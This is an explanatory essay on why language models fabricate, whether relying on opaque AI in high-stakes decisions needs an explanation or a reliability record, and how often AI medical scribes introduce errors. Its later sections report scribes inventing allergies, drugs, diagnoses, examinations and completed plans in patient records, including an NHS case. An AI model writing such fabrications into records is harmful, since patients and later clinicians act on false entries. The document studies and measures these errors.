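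Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten models from five families choose between answering and abstaining. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared the highest score it gave to any token that would begin an answer with the highest score it gave to any that would begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. On average, the difference favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

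The choice between answering and abstaining depended on a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components that promoted an answer tended to act early, while those that promoted abstention acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the later components, even to 1,000 times their normal strength, hardly changed the number of unsupported answers.

Models can also give a wrong answer while assigning substantial probability to the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model had given the possible first tokens of the correct answer a combined probability of at least 20%. These failures made up 16% of wrong answers in the smallest models and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

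In one case, the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 24% to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", the start of another accepted name. These add up to about 49%, but the most likely single token was "Mos", at 31%. Because the model always selected the most likely token, it answered incorrectly even though the tokens that began a correct answer were more likely in total.

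The headline range probably overstates how often models have the right answer available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token fitted the correct answer but the rest of its answer was wrong, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The probability the model gave to "Adam" is weak evidence that it had any support for "Adam Smith". The clearer cases, in which the model picked a wrong first token despite substantial support for the right ones, made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

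Researchers can identify neurons that help predict fabrication, but the neurons found in one test are not *the* cause of it. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes a small set of neurons whose activity reliably signals hallucination, and tests whether they also cause it. A later re-examination, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons help predict errors and that suppressing them changes accuracy. However, they were only a sample from larger groups of correlated neurons, and none appeared in the results for all three sets of questions.

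Fabrication is even harder to explain when a model acts in a changing environment. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that navigated live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box on a page that had none.

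The researchers corrected 85% of these errors by shifting the model's internal state in one direction, but this also spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Much of the effect disappeared after a minor change to the list's format. Adjusting specific components instead corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. The part of the prompt that mattered also varied from case to case, so the researchers could correct many of the errors but could not say what had caused each one.

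### Errors that rephrasing corrects

Kim and colleagues sort a model's errors without looking inside it. They repeat a question in different words, with different instructions and under different settings for choosing tokens, but add no hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. If no version is right but the model admits uncertainty at least once, they class the case as expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination.

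Researchers tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with ten paraphrases of each question. About 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So for most of the errors that rephrasing could not fix, the models would admit uncertainty under at least one version of the prompt.

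Semantic illusions and confabulations need different remedies. Seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

Even when an error is a semantic illusion, the model may not reliably produce the correct answer. In a larger trial with 30 paraphrases of each question, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly for the typical question of this kind, and Llama only 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The test also requires the correct answer in advance, so it can diagnose a known error but cannot identify which new answers are false. A user who rephrases a question and gets two different answers learns that at least one is probably wrong, but not which.

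### Which outputs will be false

Researchers can make some predictions from internal signals. Aghzal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the web model's internal state before it had produced any tokens. Given one action that would be valid and one that would not, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score difference that Nguyen and colleagues measured separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well.

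That is useful for directing a reviewer's attention, but it falls well short of saying which outputs are false. Both studies used small models whose internal states were open to researchers, and most users of commercial systems have no such access. A question can also be answerable and still receive a false answer. (Whether software built on such signals can catch enough errors in practice is a separate matter.)

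Statistical theory predicts that a pre-trained model will err more on the birthdays of obscure people than on the capitals of countries, but not which of those birthdays it will get wrong. The second premise is therefore true of individual outputs, since nobody can trace the cause of every fabrication or reliably identify the next one. But the premise is false if it means that fabrication is a mystery, because researchers can explain a good deal about why it occurs and where to expect it.

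## Does relying on a system require understanding its errors?

Under the argument's third premise, either an explanation of a language model's errors or a dependable limit on them can justify relying on it in a high-stakes decision. Some critics of AI find this too lenient because they think nothing can replace understanding. Some defenders think the demand for understanding is misguided because people already rely on drugs and experts that nobody fully understands. Much of this debate concerns older systems that classify or score cases, such as scans or loan applications, so parts of it apply only loosely to models that write text.

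### The case for requiring an explanation

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that nobody knows precisely why a model summarising a financial document chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. He argues that organisations keep these models out of many financial and safety-critical uses because developers cannot fully set limits on the models' behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Hospitals and public bodies have since adopted the models widely, but his reasoning does not depend on how many do. Amodei expects better interpretability, or understanding of what happens inside a model, to help developers set bounds on its errors. Here he values understanding as a means of limiting error, which is compatible with the third premise.

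Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants organisations to use models that people can read instead of black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. Courts in the United States, for example, use COMPAS, a secret scoring system that draws on more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. Complexity also makes data-entry mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

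Many developers keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the original in every case could replace it. The user cannot tell which explanations are wrong. A similar worry applies when a language model explains its own answer. It generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, so the explanation may be plausible without describing what produced the answer.

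Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a rule could prevent lenders from using language models to score loan applicants on a dozen recorded facts, but it would not prevent hospitals from using them to draft discharge letters, because no interpretable model can write one as well.

Another argument for understanding a system's errors is that a good record may not carry over to new conditions. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. Suppose one hospital uses portable machines mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds. The word helps to predict disease at that hospital, but relying on it would cause errors at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Tests at the first hospital would not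 reveal this problem.

The same can happen when a model behaves identically in both places. Imagine a note-writing system that fabricates something in 1% of notes on ordinary visits and 20% of notes on visits with an interpreter. If interpreters attend 5% of a clinic's visits, the overall rate is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

At a clinic where they attend 40% of visits, it is:

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

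Someone who knows only the first figure may expect 1.95% everywhere. If they also know that interpreted visits cause the trouble, they can predict the second figure before the clinic installs the system. But this knowledge is coarse, and the first clinic could get it by sorting its test results by type of visit, without looking inside the model or learning why interpreters make a difference.

### The case for a record of reliability

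Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. But surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A treatment that has done well in trials can therefore be a better choice than one supported only by a theory, even if no one can explain how it works.

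On this view, doctors who prefer a less accurate system because they can understand it will miss diagnoses that a black box would have caught. Some writers call that preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this alone is a reason for designers to take interpretability seriously, since an accurate system does little good if doctors ignore it.

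Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the case for a record a philosophical basis. They draw on reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing its next result, even if nobody can trace the calculation. Durán and Jongsma call this computational reliabilism and take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

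- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how someone built it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field

They also argue that explanations alone cannot justify relying on a system. If a second program is used to explain how the first one works, users need a reason to trust the second program. Using a third program to explain the second raises the same problem again.

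In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) treats reliability as a propensity to get things right over a suitable range of cases, so a high score on one set of test data is only partial evidence of it. Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Durán still regards it as unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing known about these supports inferring it from a face. Judging reliability this way therefore takes some understanding of the subject and the data, but not of every computation.

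Reliability may also be local. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. (Local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, and reports suggest that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities in any case.)

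Language models make it harder to say which process has to be reliable. The process behind a sentence in a clinical note can be described as a model answering a prompt, as that model summarising recorded visits, or as that model summarising visits at one clinic with one set of instructions. Each description may have a different error rate, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the generality problem. For a practical decision, the narrowest description that someone has tested is usually the most informative. If staff edit the notes, the staff are part of the process too. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) accordingly treats complementarity, in which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, as one indicator of a team's reliability.

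Reliabilism also leaves open how much error is acceptable. A system that is right "most of the time" could still put a false statement in one note out of ten. Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for action. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection, two doctors may both accept the prediction, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

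In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) argues that language models can at best pass on information reliably, and that a society that depends on them will gradually lose its understanding as many people accept reliable answers without grasping the reasons for them. Fewer people would then be able to notice when a model was wrong. Hila still allows people who lack the reasons for a claim to rely on a source if they consistently assess its reliability, but holds that professionals have a duty to apply these standards in their own fields.

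### How far models resemble drugs

A clinical trial tests one substance, at stated doses, on a defined group of patients, and the substance will be the same next year. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, points out that aspirin's mechanism is constant, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Commercial language models change when a developer replaces one version with another, and users change the prompts, settings and source documents. When testers raised the effort setting on one of Google's models, which is like changing a drug's dose, the model guessed almost three times as often on a closed-book test.

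An accurate system can become inaccurate when the world changes, even if its algorithm stays the same. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that has correctly learned to suspect serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system may still overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have become dangerous. The hospital may not notice, because patients who had unnecessary surgery look the same as patients whom surgery cured. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, and not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, would reveal the overtreatment.

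An organisation can make the analogy with drugs closer by fixing the model version, the prompt and the permitted use, and testing again when any of them changes. But it cannot control whose cases the system handles, and these may differ from the cases used in testing. Drugs have this problem too, since doctors often treat patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials.

Two other differences between drugs and AI systems are harder to remove. People design algorithms but did not design how aspirin acts on the body, so developers have more responsibility for making algorithms intelligible. A fabrication also spreads in a way that a failed drug does not. The next doctor can see that a patient is still ill after taking a tablet that does nothing, but may believe a model's false entry of a heart condition in the patient's record and prescribe for it.

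The drug analogy therefore shows that people can responsibly use something without knowing how it works. It does not support approving language models in general, because regulators do not approve drugs in general either.

### How far models resemble human experts

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer, for example, can explain a refusal without knowing how much the applicant's clothes influenced it. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues similarly suggest that people wrongly believe they understand human decision-making.

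Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states the argument so that its steps are easier to examine:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

The second step is doubtful even if the first is true. Opacity may do less harm in humans than in AI systems because people have developed other ways to deal with human error.

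One way to check a person's work is to ask questions about it. If a nurse has written "chest pain since March", a colleague can ask where that came from, and the nurse may remember the patient's words or admit to being unsure. A language model will answer the same question, but its answer need not reflect how it came to write the phrase. People also misremember and make up reasons afterwards, so their advantage over the model is a matter of degree.

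Another safeguard is to impose sanctions. A doctor who invents a symptom may lose the right to practise, and that threat encourages care. Nobody can punish a model, but a regulator can punish the person or company that uses it. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already answer for MRI scanners and other equipment they do not fully understand. However, making someone responsible for a model's output does not give that person the time or means to find its errors.

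People's errors may also be less alike than those of copies of one model. Suppose two doctors each misread 5% of scans, and their mistakes are independent. Both will misread the same scan in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05), so a second opinion is a powerful check. If both instead accept the reading of one model that misreads 5% of scans, they will agree on the wrong answer in 5% of cases, 20 times as often. Real doctors' errors are not independent, because doctors learn from the same textbooks. Much of the profession shared the mistake of radical mastectomy, for example. Once found, a shared fault in a model can be quicker to fix than one shared by doctors, because there is one system to correct rather than thousands of people to retrain.

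Opacity alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a person to a model. A better basis for comparison is how often each errs on the same task, how serious those errors are, and how many of them other people catch.

### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, although people often use the words interchangeably. A painter relies on a ladder by climbing it. If a rung breaks, the painter may blame the manufacturer, but the ladder has not betrayed anyone. On this view, trust exposes a person to betrayal as well as disappointment. Some philosophers conclude that we can trust only agents who can recognise that someone depends on them, account for what they did and accept blame. Language models do not appear to meet this condition, however accurate they become.

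*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reaches a similar conclusion by dividing trust into the beliefs that someone is competent, sincere and caring. Engineers can test a machine's competence, and customers can judge whether its builders were sincere about what it does, but a machine cannot care. So instead of expecting machines to look after us, we learn their safe operating range. Chip manufacturers, for instance, measure errors as they raise the clock speed, then warn buyers not to exceed a certain speed. According to the article, nobody has defined such a range for language models. This is a serious objection to relying on them, but it would still apply if they could care.

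Other accounts of trust have weaker requirements. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) would base trust in AI as a source of knowledge on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. They also hold that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

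A hospital can use a note-writing system without first settling this dispute. Even if nobody can trust the software in the fuller sense, the hospital can still have good evidence for relying on it. But it does have to trust some people in that sense, including the supplier who reports the test results and the staff who are supposed to report faults.

### When checking is cheap

An explanation is least needed when someone can easily check whether an output is true. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two uses of a language model. In one, the model produces a plausible citation purely from patterns in text, and nothing in that process would reveal that the work does not exist. In the other, the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. Reynolds says the second arrangement has corrective control because it can detect and repair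 a new error. The term applies to the model together with its tools and reviewers, so the same model can have it in one workplace and lack it in another.

The check has to be independent enough of the output. Asking a model the same question twice may expose an inconsistency, but both answers can repeat the same false belief. Reynolds predicts that self-consistency checks will help most when the problem is incoherence, and access to records when the model lacks the relevant facts. A check also covers only what it tests, so a lawyer who looks up a court case to confirm that it exists still has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument.

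Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a fabrication, *H* the cost of acting on it, *d* the share of fabrications that the check catches and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is *pH*. With it, the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. The check is therefore worth making when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *H*

Suppose a citation has a 1% chance of being invented, an invented one costs £20,000, and a lookup catches 95% of them. The lookup is worth making if it costs less than £190, which it almost certainly does. If the chance of invention were 0.01%, the lookup would have to cost less than £1.90. This calculation requires an estimate of how often the model invents citations, but not an explanation of why it does. The calculation also applies only if a check is possible. If a clinic has kept no recording of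 a consultation, someone who later reads the note of it may have nothing to compare it with.

A lawyer who reads every cited case relies on the court's records rather than the model, so the third premise does not restrict this kind of use.

### When someone is owed reasons

The third premise is too lenient for some decisions, which require reasons as well as a low error rate. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses only one applicant in a thousand. A refused applicant still cannot tell from that figure whether the refusal was a mistake, or what evidence would correct it. Giving people reasons lets them challenge a decision, and treats them as entitled to an account of how public power affects them.

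The law sometimes imposes the same duty. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders can't use opaque models because they are legally required to explain their decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rudin noted in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the regulation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If it does not, a lender could comply by giving an explanation that is merely plausible.

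Explaining a decision is different from explaining the model behind it. An applicant who is told "Your income was £200 above the limit" can dispute that with a payslip, whereas a map of the model's internal activity gives them nothing to dispute. An official who has checked the income and the rule can give that reason without knowing how the model works, but it must be the actual ground for the refusal. If the model rejected the applicant because of a missing form and the official cited the income limit afterwards, the applicant may prove their income is lower and be refused again.

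In medicine, a system's recommendation can also contain a value judgement. Véliz and colleagues describe a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Neither the doctor nor the patient can tell whether it has prioritised a longer life over less pain, so the patient may consent to a priority they do not share. Durán and Jongsma attribute such problems to a lack of choice rather than to opacity. They propose that the system rank several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each, so that the doctor and patient can discuss what matters to the patient. That works only if the listed risks are real. A fabricated side effect could lead a patient to reject the best treatment while seeming to make an informed choice.

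## What happens when AI writes or summarises medical records?

Clinicians increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. Doctors who treat the patient later may base decisions on that note, although the scribe makes no medical decisions itself. The main safeguard is the clinician, who should read and correct each draft before signing it. How much correcting the clinician has to do depends on the number and kind of errors in the drafts.

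### How an error enters the record

A scribe typically works in four steps:

1. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript.
2. A language model rewrites the transcript as a note, often under fixed headings such as history, examination and plan.
3. The clinician edits and approves the note, which then enters the patient's record.
4. Staff or software reuse the record in referral letters, prescriptions and later notes.

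Errors can arise in either of the first two steps. The speech recognition may get a drug's name wrong, and the language model may misinterpret a correct transcript or add something that nobody said. The University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* explains that many scribes interpret a conversation according to what a clinician would be likely to say. It gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to give up smoking and then finds a note about avoiding house fires. Headings may also lead to additions. In the notes that a model has learned from, text usually follows the heading "Examination", so the model is likely to write something there even when no examination took place.

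Fortune (2025) reported that an AI-written summary in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) recorded diabetes and angina in a patient who had neither, and named a hospital that does not exist. The errors entered the patient's record, and the patient later received an invitation to diabetic screening. A prescription for either illness would have been worse than an unnecessary appointment, and would also have made the false diagnosis look better supported. The rules for this type of tool already required a clinician to review its output before it entered the record.

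### What patients have found

Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, began to study scribes after patients complained of errors in their records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes several cases that the watchdog made public in August 2026. They include three different kinds of error:

- **Invention.** A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor discussed it.
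- **Probable mishearing.** A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
- **Omission.** A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

In another case, the scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was led to believe they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. This error is harder to classify because it was an omission that produced a false diagnosis. A reviewer who looked only for invented content might miss it, since the word "demyelination" appears in the source.

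Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) draws on 44 stories from people who chose to send them in. Several had found errors that their clinicians had missed. One patient who spotted a misdiagnosis was a healthcare professional, and most patients are less well placed to notice. Another person wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. A self-selected sample like this cannot show how common errors are. In a poll that Healthwatch commissioned, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware that anyone had used a scribe. Many of those appointments did not involve one, but some patients may not have known that theirs did.

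The auditor general of Ontario, Canada, found similar faults when reviewing tests in which AI scribes transcribed two simulated consultations. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), products the provincial government had recommended regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information.

### One note in three

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of scribe errors. In June and August 2026, the researchers put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of these, 57 were recordings of British primary-care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated visits to American clinics, and 40 were written by the researchers. Scribes B and C received audio, while Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation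 in different formats. Together, the scribes produced 565 notes.

The researchers used other language models to look for errors. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, checking for one specific kind of error on each of eleven passes and for any other kind on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then checked each of these against the full note and transcript. The researchers told both models to reject a proposed error if they could defend doing so. Where the two disagreed, a third model decided. This panel upheld 618 of the proposed errors, some of which are duplicates.

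At least one upheld error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes. That is 31.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.0% to 35.6%.

Some of these errors might not have occurred in a hospital that connects its scribe to patients' records. The three products had no records to draw on, and they often invented a missing detail instead of leaving it blank. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an upheld error falls to 24.8%.

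The overall rate also depends on the mix of products and consultations. The share of notes with an upheld error was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, partly because Scribe A never had to interpret speech. Scribe A also wrote half of the notes, which lowers the overall rate. Weighting the products equally would give a rate of about 35%. Leaving out the researchers' own scenarios, some of which contained deliberate traps, raises the rate to about 37%, so those scenarios did not inflate it.

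Only some of the errors are fabrications. Of the 618 findings, 33.5% were wrong details, 29.3% additions, 23.1% omissions and 7.4% irrelevant or misplaced text. The rest did not fit the scheme. Additions and wrong details can overlap, because a note that changes "last December" to a specific year both alters the patient's words and invents a fact.

The most dangerous examples involve medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but Scribe C recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

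Other notes recorded plans as already carried out. One listed a heart tracing as done that day, although the patient still had to arrange it with reception. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace. Scribe A's note recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint. Every word of that entry had a source in the conversation, but the note left out the clinician's change of mind.

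Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. Scribe C's note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues found about 13 distinct errors of this kind in ten consultations. They give no rate because they do not know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone.

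These notes typically recorded what a patient had reported as something a clinician had observed. The description of the rash may be accurate, but the examination is fabricated. This matters because a later doctor will give more weight to a colleague's observation than to a patient's account over the telephone.

Two doctors checked samples of the findings. A physician who co-wrote the study agreed with 20 of 21, and a clinician with no other part in it agreed with 12 of 12. The samples also included, without labels, 13 proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected. The doctors judged all 13 to be genuine. The panel may have been too strict, or the doctors may have been inclined to agree with whatever they saw, since between them they dismissed only one of 46 items.

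Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in persuading hospitals to evaluate scribes. They used none of the company's products in the study, and published their prompts and the evidence for every finding, but not the notes or the scribes' names. A hospital can therefore repeat the method on a product it uses, at about $530 in model fees for 565 notes, but it cannot check the published figure for Scribe C.

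### How the standard of review changes the rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the error rate depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, again using the same transcripts and settings but a different instruction. They had originally told the model to reject any proposed error it defensibly could, but now told it to uphold any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

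| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of proposed errors that Claude upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the instruction, a researcher could report that about a quarter of the same notes contain an error or that nearly all do. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction.

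The lenient review upheld every proposed error that the full panel upheld, and many more. Some of the difference comes from text under the wrong heading, where the panel upheld 4.3% of proposed errors and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A strict reviewer can easily defend leaving a misplaced sentence where it is, even if it is worth moving.

Neither rate is the true one, because people disagree about what a note should contain. They disagree less about fabrications than about omissions, because a reviewer can usually check in the transcript whether something was said, but must judge whether a missing fact was important. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions.

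This difference affects what the study can show about the kinds of error scribes make. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues review, human experts found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, against 23.1% in the new study. The panel's strictness about omissions could account for much of that gap. If it had upheld omissions as readily as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest group. The results are closer when measured by the share of notes with an omission. In a pilot study by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians who assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported an accidental omission in 18% of them, and the panel found one in 15.4%.

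Other researchers have seen their error rates change in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite one company's team that flagged errors in 35.2% of notes, but in only 9.1% after it began to count clinically reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation.

A supplier's promise of errors in fewer than 5% of notes is the kind of dependable limit that the third premise accepts only if the supplier also states what counts as an error and who counted the errors. Even then, a hospital would need to know how many of the remaining errors its clinicians catch. Fox and colleagues counted errors in drafts but did not measure what happened when someone reviewed them. They also did not test the scribes in real clinics, in hospital wards or in languages other than English.

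### From sentences to notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by a language model and classed 1.47% of them as hallucinations. They also judged that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers work at Tortus AI, which develops scribe software.

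A rate per sentence looks small because a note contains many sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, and the sentences are independent, the chance that the note contains at least one hallucination is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. One poor recording can cause errors in several sentences. A model that has invented a diagnosis may also invent a matching medicine and follow-up appointment. Some consultations are harder to transcribe than others, for instance because two people talk at once.

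If hallucinations cluster, fewer notes contain them but the affected notes contain more. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, a 30-sentence note has 0.44 hallucinated sentences on average. That would mean 44% of notes were affected if none had more than one hallucinated sentence, but only about 15% if every affected note had three. Measuring how often notes contain a fabrication therefore requires counting the affected notes directly.

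The errors that Fox and colleagues found were somewhat clustered. More than half of the notes had no upheld error, while one had 18 findings. By the lowest estimate, the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. If 265 errors were scattered at random over the 565 notes, they would affect about 37% of them, but the researchers found errors in only 31.3%.

The 36% and 31.3% figures do not confirm each other because they measure different things. The doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinated sentences. The panel also counted omissions and misplaced text, but ignored many errors that a more lenient reviewer would have included.

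### Whether clinicians write better notes

Clinicians also leave things out of their notes and misremember what patients said. A hospital considering an AI scribe needs to know whether the scribe's notes contain more errors than clinicians' own. Healthwatch considers this unclear, and Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison.

Palm and colleagues (2025) compared an AI scribe's notes with notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. Fox and colleagues report that reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. All the authors had ties to the company that makes the scribe, so they had no obvious reason to make its notes look worse. However, the reviewers answered only one yes-or-no question about each note, and they probably counted some reasonable inferences as hallucinations, since they flagged a fifth of the physicians'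 notes.

Because the reviewers asked the same question about both sets of notes, the 11-point gap is more informative than either rate alone. But a gap can also depend on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues switched to the lenient instruction, the largest ratio between any two products' shares of proposed errors upheld fell from 4.5 to 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

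Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in which eleven AI scribes and eighteen people wrote notes on five standardised primary-care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. According to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a news report on the study, the AI notes scored lower on all ten attributes, and one of the largest gaps was in thoroughness. The scores measure quality, which includes completeness and style as well as accuracy, so they do not show that the AI scribes fabricated more often.

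Ratings on this scale may also be inconsistent. Fox and colleagues cite an older study that used the scale Reddy's team adapted. Two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency-department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. Inconsistent raters add noise, which would make a real difference harder to detect. Noise alone would not normally favour people on every attribute, although a rater who dislikes a note may mark it down on everything.

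Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group, a large American medical practice, wrote an editorial on the study. They wanted future research to use real consultations and to weigh the quality of notes against the relief scribes seem to give clinicians.

The evidence for that relief is fairly good. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, reports that both scribes significantly reduced the physicians' task load on a standard scale, by 39.9 points for DAX Copilot and 31.7 for Nabla. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians, burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8%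 after 30 days with a scribe. That study compared the same clinicians before and after, so something other than the scribe may have contributed.

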